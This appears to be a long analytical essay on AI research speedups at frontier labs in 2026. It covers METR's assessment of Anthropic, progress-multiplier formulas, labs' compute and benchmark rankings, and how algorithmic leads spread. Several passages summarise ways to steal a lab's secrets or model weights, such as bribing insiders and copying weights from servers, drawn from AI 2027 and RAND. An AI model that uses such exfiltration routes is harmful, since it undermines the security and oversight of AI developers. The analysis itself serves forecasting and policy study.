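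In early November, before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read it as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

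Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

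METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though it says this figure is very uncertain. AI's contribution has grown over time, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it has lasted.

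The result surprised people who had expected AI to help much less. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement in more open-ended work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks that Anthropic's index probably contains more coding tasks and agentic tasks (those in which AI works through many steps by itself) than Epoch AI's. Those skills matter for AI research, so Anthropic's index may be a better guide to research ability than to general capability.

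Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics question METR's independence, because its access depends on the company's cooperation.

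Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions partly by arguing that details of what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

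### From overall speed to the progress multiplier

METR measured overall progress, so its figure isn't a progress multiplier. If AI caused the whole speedup, an overall speed of v implies a multiplier of 2v − 1 under the half-and-half rule. If AI caused only 80% of it, the multiplier is 1 + 1.6 × (v − 1). The table applies both formulas to the published estimates.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Overall speed | Multiplier if AI caused all of the speedup | Multiplier if AI caused 80% |
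|---|---|---|---|
| METR, low end | 1.3x | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x | at least 2.0 | at least 1.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| METR, index alone | 1.9x | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| METR, best guess | 2x | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| METR, high end | 3x | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The half-and-half assumption matters less than the uncertainty in the speedup. METR's best guess and its 80% share give a multiplier of 3.0 if algorithms supply 41% of normal growth, and 2.4 if they supply 59%. Cotra similarly estimates that algorithmic progress is perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

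Two other problems with the conversion would make the true multiplier higher than the table's. AI was already giving researchers some help between March 2024 and October 2025, so comparing with that period understates the gain over having no AI. Ideas also get harder to find as algorithms improve, which slows progress even if AI is as useful as before. On the other hand, the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, which would make the true multiplier lower.

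Cotra then estimates how much faster AI must make the researchers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour speedup is the square of the algorithmic speedup, so speeding up algorithmic progress by 2x to 3x requires researchers to do 4 to 9 times as much work. Because researchers have already found the easiest ideas, she raises this to perhaps 10x. That is close to the 12x in Anthropic's polls, but the agreement isn't strong evidence for either number, since the polls are unreliable and her estimate depends on how research uses compute.

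To produce a progress multiplier of 2.6, researchers would need to be about 5 times as productive with the previous section's compute exponent of 0.4, and about 18 times as productive with its exponent of two-thirds. These figures don't allow for ideas getting harder to find. A 12x gain in labour produces a smaller progress multiplier when compute limits research more tightly.

### Can the speedup sustain itself?

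A multiplier above 1 doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating without more chips or people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors call that a self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen. Their model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and greater effort finds better algorithms. With staff and compute fixed, the loop accelerates if

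return to research × gain in effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is estimated as the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The third term comes from measurements of how capability rises with training compute, which imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index.

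With a return of 1, research effort must at least double each time software efficiency doubles, or each doubling will take longer than the last. A doubling adds only 4.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

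The required gain depends strongly on the assumed return to research. If software efficiency has grown sixfold a year while effort has tripled, the required gain falls to about 9.4% a point, barely above the estimate. At Ho's best guess of tenfold growth, it falls to 7.3%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold as labs began to use coding agents heavily, which would raise the required gain again.

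The 9% comes from the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. The paper suggests another way to estimate it, using the share of a lab's research budget that goes to running AI researchers, which labs don't publish. If greater capability can substitute for running more copies, older estimates of that trade-off imply a gain of 0.15% to 0.3% in effective AI labour for each 1% gain in capability on the paper's scale. A lab that spent a fifth of its budget on AI researchers would then gain only 3% to 6% in research effort from each index point. To reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half its budget on them.

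Naam is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His view and METR's finding of a doubling can both be right, because Anthropic's compute and staff have kept growing. If both are right, the doubling is a real gain that AI couldn't continue without that growth.

The Cunningham model also shows how a loop could sustain itself for a while and then stop. Suppose AI is good at making code run efficiently but poor at designing new models. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has made most of the gains that are easy to check, progress would again depend on the parts of research it can't speed up. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident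 in that conclusion.

During 2026, forecasters have come to expect automation sooner, though their forecasts give dates and don't estimate the current speedup. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote in November that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all.

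### No comparison between labs

A lead depends on how much faster AI makes one lab's research than another's, and no published measure compares labs' speedups. Anthropic's figures compare the company with its own past. OpenAI reports agent time, task success and numbers of experiments, which can't be converted into an overall speed. Naam has some data on Google, and he complains that Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI. METR has made the first outside assessment, but it covers one lab and relies on that lab's records.

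Public models don't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic hasn't released the models behind its speedup, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that someone looking only at released models could make a case that progress had not accelerated, apart from a jump with Mythos. The same could be true of OpenAI or Google, whose unreleased models outsiders haven't measured in this way.

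The missing comparison greatly affects the size of the lead. Suppose AI multiplies a leader's research speed by 2.6, and software efficiency would triple each year without AI. Against a follower with the same staff and chips but no AI help, the leader's efficiency advantage would grow by a factor of 5.8 in a year, ignoring diminishing returns. If AI also doubled the follower's research speed, perhaps because the follower rented the leader's released models, the advantage would grow by a factor of 1.9.

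McCandlish's reason for the redactions is weak evidence that rivals are behind, since a roadmap would be useful only to labs that don't already know what is in it. But he would have the same reason if rivals had different methods that were just as good. Mother Jones reports that six METR employees are to have much the same access to Anthropic's offices and researchers as its own staff. If evaluators had similar access to a second lab and ran the same tests on both labs' unreleased models, they could measure the difference directly.

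## Have labs with more compute caught up with labs ahead of them?

Outsiders can compare the labs' chips and released models, but not yet their research speeds. From 2024 to late 2026, there is no clear case of a lab using more compute to overtake a better rival and stay ahead. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2026 after a year with about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. Meta and xAI built some of the world's largest chip clusters and were still more than half a year behind the best models at the start of September 2026. Google took the lead twice in 2025 and lost it within weeks each time.

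This is weak evidence about the effect of compute. There are only five labs, and a lab with good models attracts customers and investors who pay for more chips. Compute and capability would therefore tend to be correlated even if extra chips did little to improve the models.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many H100-equivalents each of the five labs used for research, training and running models. The table gives its median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. xAI has been called SpaceXAI since SpaceX acquired it.

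| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) |

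The estimate of OpenAI's compute is among the firmest. Epoch AI converted the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gave nearly the same total. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI widened the uncertainty interval. It also checked the estimate against Amazon's data centres, two of which probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents.

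DeepMind's figure is the least certain, because Google owns far more chips than its lab uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks roughly 69% were running. Half of those served Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or about 46% of the running chips. The same problem affects Meta, which uses perhaps half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

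DeepMind could therefore have had either more or less compute than OpenAI. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have had a narrow lead, and is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five labs together probably used less than half. Other companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute by then, up from 63% in early 2024.

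Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They owned about 1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic alone was using. These figures leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers have estimated that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite US export controls, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

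AI 2027's compute forecast gives its leading lab 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027 and puts xAI slightly ahead of Anthropic. At the end of 2025, however, Anthropic used almost twice as much compute as xAI.

### Compute rank and capability rank

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index, so all scores in the table come from the 1 September 2026 edition. The table shows the best model each lab had released by each date.

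| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 (o1) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 135.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 134.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| SpaceXAI | 130.8 (Grok-2) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |
| Meta | 129.0 (Llama 3.1) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |

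At the end of 2025, the three labs with the most compute also ranked highest in capability, in the same order. Meta was fourth in compute but last in capability, far behind SpaceXAI, which had fewer chips. Eight months later, Anthropic had moved from third to first in capability. It led OpenAI by only 0.8 points, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the two were effectively level.

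The other three labs, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, were 5 to 7 points behind the best model in September. The best models had passed Google's score in early March and the other two labs' scores in early February, so by the backward-looking measure Google was six months behind and SpaceXAI and Meta were seven months behind.

Having more chips did not guarantee third place either. A model from Moonshot, a Chinese lab with little compute, scored 157.3, slightly above Google's best. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which uses a different set of tests, also placed Moonshot's model ahead of SpaceXAI's and Meta's in July. Moonshot must have had much less compute than either company, unless it was renting a great deal abroad.

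### Anthropic, ahead with fewer chips

Anthropic had less compute partly by choice. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players". The blogger taekim thought Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In June, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record on Epoch AI's index.

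The labs don't publish the training compute of these models, which would show whose methods were more efficient, but their research and development compute is a rough substitute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and that Anthropic used more than half. If Anthropic's share was 60%, it had about 82% of OpenAI's research compute measured in chips at the end of the year, but only about 51% measured by spending over the whole year, because Anthropic's cloud bill was $6.8 billion and OpenAI's was $16.3 billion.

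Those two ratios imply that Anthropic's methods were 1.2 to 2 times as efficient as OpenAI's. At the twelvefold annual growth used earlier, that is an algorithmic lead of one to three months. The estimate assumes that both labs put the same fraction of their research compute into their best model, which may be badly wrong. OpenAI might have used a larger share of its compute on projects unrelated to its flagship model.

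The compute gap had also narrowed by the time Anthropic set its records. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's advantage fell from 1.8 times Anthropic's compute to 1.5 times. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic therefore did not have far fewer chips than OpenAI when it built its later models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

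Anthropic's best scores also take a lot of inference compute. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, which is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Fable 5.1 wrote nearly three times as much text per task and cost $7.63 a task, against $3.26 for Astra. Prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to compute. But the difference suggests that OpenAI was better at getting the same result for less, which matters to a lab that runs thousands of its own AI researchers.

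The pattern continued in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the version of the index then in use, three points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this lead depends on running Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI had already regained first place in September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 on a later edition of that index than the one in the table.

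OpenAI had about 1.5 times the compute for a year, but that did not keep it ahead. We can't tell from this case whether three or five times the compute would have.

### Meta, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta is the best example of a company that tried to catch up again by buying compute. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.6 points below the best model of the time on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI had passed Maverick's score seven months earlier.

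Chips were probably not the main reason. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run Meta disclosed that year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, about a third of the cluster. Meta never released the model.

Meta then changed its staff and increased its compute at the same time. It hired researchers from rival labs, spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and promised its new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI estimates that the lab's compute quadrupled during 2025. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4. Muse Spark scored 152.6, 6 points behind the best model.

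The gap then stopped shrinking for a while. In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points behind, and the best models had passed its score six months earlier. Meta's lag in months was hardly shorter than when it released Llama 4. This comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because the first reasoning models abruptly raised the best score in September 2024, which makes Llama 4's lag in months look shorter than its gap in points would suggest.

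Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, and for a few days it seemed to have caught up with OpenAI on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, only 61 points on that version. Artificial Analysis (2026) had given the same score to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 led with 66. A follower could therefore match Astra on those tests by matching an older OpenAI model.

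Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index came out the same month, with harder programming tasks and a new test of office work. Astra scores 53 on it, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scores 48 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47. Meta had overtaken OpenAI's July model but was still two points behind Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. That puts Meta about three months behind, a smaller gap than in the August result. But the two results come from different indexes, so the difference may be due more to the tests than to Meta.

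Meta's recovery shows that a rich company can rebuild a failing lab in about a year. It's unclear how much of the recovery came from chips, because the new researchers arrived at the same time and brought knowledge of how other labs work.

### xAI and the largest training run

xAI had the largest known training run in 2025, that of Grok 4, but never the most compute. At 30% of their rated speed, 200,000 H100s would need a little over three months for a run of that size. That was the whole of Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built in Memphis, apart from some chips it added later. OpenAI used more chips in total, but it was also serving hundreds of millions of people. xAI had few customers and could give one model nearly everything it had.

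xAI's attempt to catch up with OpenAI by using more compute almost worked for a month in 2025. In July, when xAI was only two years old, its Grok 4 scored 146.9 on Epoch AI's index, less than a point below OpenAI's o3-pro, which was then the best model. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored three points higher despite its much smaller training run. xAI released no better model for the rest of the year, so it ended December with a best score that OpenAI had passed in April.

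xAI's experience suggests that compute can get a new lab close to the frontier quickly, since a two-year-old company could hardly have matched OpenAI's accumulated research in any other way. Staying there was harder. The lab trained its models with a smaller fleet than any of its four rivals had, so its later difficulties are also what one would expect if total compute mattered more than the size of one run.

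SpaceXAI's position in 2026 is harder to explain by a shortage of chips. By the middle of the year, it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use, close to what Anthropic had used six months earlier while developing the models that took the lead. Grok 4.6 still scored 6 points below Claude Fable 5. Some of SpaceXAI's chips had only recently come into service, however, and a lab needs months to develop a model with new chips. xAI finished the second phase of Colossus 1 around February 2025 and released Grok 4 in July. At that pace, models that use the chips installed in the first half of 2026 would appear around the end of the year.

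### Google, with research and chips of its own

Google has the strongest combination of resources. Its researchers invented the Transformer, and it designs its own chips, TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind pays under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half the cloud price of Nvidia's chips. In 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, spent almost $17 billion on a budget line that consists mostly of AI research. That is about 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, DeepMind may have had more chips for research than OpenAI did.

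DeepMind has used its compute to stay near the front, but it has not held the lead for long. Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. Gemini 3 Pro set another record on 18 November, and GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later. By September 2026, Google's best score came from a model in its smaller, cheaper Flash line, because it had not released a new model in its larger Pro line since February.

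Google then sped up, and in the autumn its Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in mid-November. A few days later, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Carbon as well. Carbon scored 60 and Fable 5.2 scored 65.

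Google's rise is the closest thing in the record to a lab with ample compute catching up. Google was about six months behind in September by one index and briefly first in the autumn by another. More chips may have helped, but Google could equally have held back larger models that were nearly ready.

Google also uses its chips to run Search, advertising and YouTube, and rents many of them to other companies. Epoch AI mentions observers who think Google's confidence in DeepMind has weakened in 2026. If they are right, the lab may be getting a smaller share of the chips than Google's total would suggest. New chips keep arriving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025, but some of those chips go to Anthropic, one of the largest customers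 for Google's hardware.

### Renting chips to a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of its newer data centre, Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than twice its compute bill for 2025. A competitor is therefore now using the chips that trained Grok 4. SpaceX has since agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month, and a smaller amount of capacity to Reflection AI, a start-up, for $150 million a month.

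The Google deal costs about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, if the GPUs are Nvidia Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes. Large customers were paying around $1.20 to $1.50 under long contracts in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that rental prices have risen about 30% during 2026. On those figures, Google is paying more than twice the going rate, even though it owns more AI compute than any other company. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had already reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

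These deals affect whether extra chips can offset better algorithms. A follower with spare compute can train its own models or rent the compute to a lab whose models bring in more money per chip. If the leader can pay more than the follower could earn with the same chips, the follower has a reason to rent them out. If it does, the leader gets more chips because its algorithms are better.

Anthropic fits this account fairly well. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the Colossus deal followed in May. Investors can also pay for compute before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

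SpaceX's managers may have had reasons for the rental other than thinking Anthropic would make better use of the chips, though. SpaceX rented out its older site while expanding the newer one, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027. Even after the Google deal, SpaceXAI should have more compute for itself than at the end of 2025. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and large rental income would have appealed to investors.

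Several things limit how much compute such a market can move. Cloud contracts commonly last five years, so most chips can't change hands quickly. US export controls restrict what Chinese labs can buy. Owners also have to value the rent more than the advantage of denying chips to a rival. SpaceX, which ranked fifth in compute, chose the rent in 2026, when its lab was months behind and had little chance of taking the lead soon. A company that thought it was about to win, or that feared the leader's next model, might refuse to rent out its chips at any price.

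The labs with the most revenue can't increase their share of the world's compute indefinitely. In Epoch AI's example, two labs together hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could add chips only about as fast as the industry made them, and few rivals would have spare capacity to rent to them.

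## How long does a lab keep an algorithmic advantage?

If a researcher tells a rival lab about a better training method, both labs can use it, whereas SpaceX can't use the chips in a data centre it rents to Anthropic. A lead in algorithms therefore shrinks as ideas spread, unless the leader finds new ones as quickly as its rivals pick up the old ones. In 2026 the best open-weight models have matched the leading labs' released models after roughly four to seven months, often with much less training compute. That lag is the best available guide to how long an algorithmic advantage lasts, but it leaves out the models and methods that the leading labs keep private.

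### How methods leave a lab

Labs used to publish their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now reach other labs mainly when employees change jobs. Rivals can also discover the same method independently, even if the first lab keeps it secret.

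Chinese labs have stayed more open. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, argues that they have little reason for secrecy until they get close to the frontier, because before then their discoveries are unlikely to help American labs.

An algorithmic idea takes up very little space. Dean estimates that a leading lab's most valuable insights from one month fit in about 10 kilobytes of text, or a few pages. He estimates that around 1,000 employees have broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He also says that stealing secrets requires about a million times less data than stealing a model's weights, though his figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

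Hiring one of those employees is therefore a good way to learn a rival's methods. Meta improved after it recruited from other labs, which fits this account, although its AI lab's compute also quadrupled in 2025.

Researchers who leave a lab can take algorithmic ideas with them more easily than data, and Ho thinks better data may explain most software progress. A departing researcher can remember how a lab filtered its training text, but not the text itself or the thousands of practice tasks the lab built for reinforcement learning. The new employer would have to spend money and compute to recreate them. If Ho is right, rivals gain less of a lab's advantage by hiring its staff than they would if that advantage came from a few clever algorithms.

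Spies, like recruiters, can get a lab's secrets through its employees. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American lab's secrets leak them to China, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. He bases this loosely on the Manhattan Project. He expects about 2,000 employees to have such access in 2026, so 1% would be 20 people.

Attackers may not need a spy. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways for outsiders to get hold of a lab's methods. The experts consulted for it rated human spying and weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes even for amateurs. Employees also give secrets away by accident, in casual conversation or at conferences.

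### Learning from a released model

A follower can benefit from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. This is easiest with an open-weight model, which the follower can download, study and train further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can reveal some of the innovations used to produce them. Leading American labs prevent this by keeping their best models closed, so customers can only send requests and receive answers.

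A rival can still train its own model on those answers. This process, called distillation, may pass on some skills better than others.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on joint tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model they had tested, but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible, since a lab that distills a leader's model learns little about skills that model refuses to demonstrate, but a test of capabilities can't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

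A follower can also rent the leader's released model for research and so gain part of the leader's progress multiplier. By AI 2027's multipliers for January 2027, a rival with staff and chips equal to OpenBrain's would do research a third as fast as OpenBrain if it had no AI help, and two-thirds as fast if it could rent the latest Agent-1.

The leader has more control over this channel than over the others because it can choose its customers. MIRI mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A ban hurts the follower less if other labs sell models nearly as good. Renting also puts the follower at a disadvantage because the leader can spend the income on chips.

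### What stolen weights are worth

A thief who takes a model's weights can use the model for research. AI 2027 estimates that if China stole Agent-1 in early 2026, its research speed would rise by "nearly 50%". Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the theft would give China almost the same speedup.

That is close to the most the theft could be worth, since it assumes that Chinese researchers would otherwise get almost no help from AI. If their own models already made them 1.2 times as fast, Agent-1 would make them only 25% faster. They would also need enough chips to run many copies of it. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public at about the same time, so a Chinese lab that managed to rent it would get much of the same benefit without stealing it.

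In the scenario, China's leaders debate whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, because they may get only one chance before OpenBrain tightens its security. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2. The thieves copy its weights, about 3 terabytes, in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft. The theft cuts the gap to a month or two, since OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March. But the stolen model doesn't include the improvements OpenBrain makes afterwards, and by August DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. OpenBrain has also closed many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. By AI 2027's estimate, a similar theft would then take more than three months.

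### How far behind are open models?

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the four-month lag mentioned earlier by comparing the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier closed models. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. They recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and used a lenient test, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

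The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. This is closer to the stricter figure. Epoch AI had previously used the lenient test and found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking is narrowing, according to AISI, which tests the most dangerous skills of new models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because the test included only a few networks. Open models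 from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

Other measurements give similar lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is older, gives a general range of four to eight months.

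| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, by Epoch AI | 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking, by AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
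| Hacking, by AISI | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has grown slightly while AISI's has shrunk, so the trend is unclear. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The true gap is probably wider than most of these figures, because developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they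 are.

Released models also say little about what labs have internally. A lab usually finishes a model some months before it releases it, and may never release it. If both labs delay, then

lag inside the labs = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a leader waits three months to release its models, a follower waits one, and the follower releases a comparable model four months after the leader does, the follower is six months behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, and the public's view of the frontier falls increasingly far behind. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic, whose recent speedup rests partly on unreleased models.

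### DeepSeek R1, a fast follower with little compute

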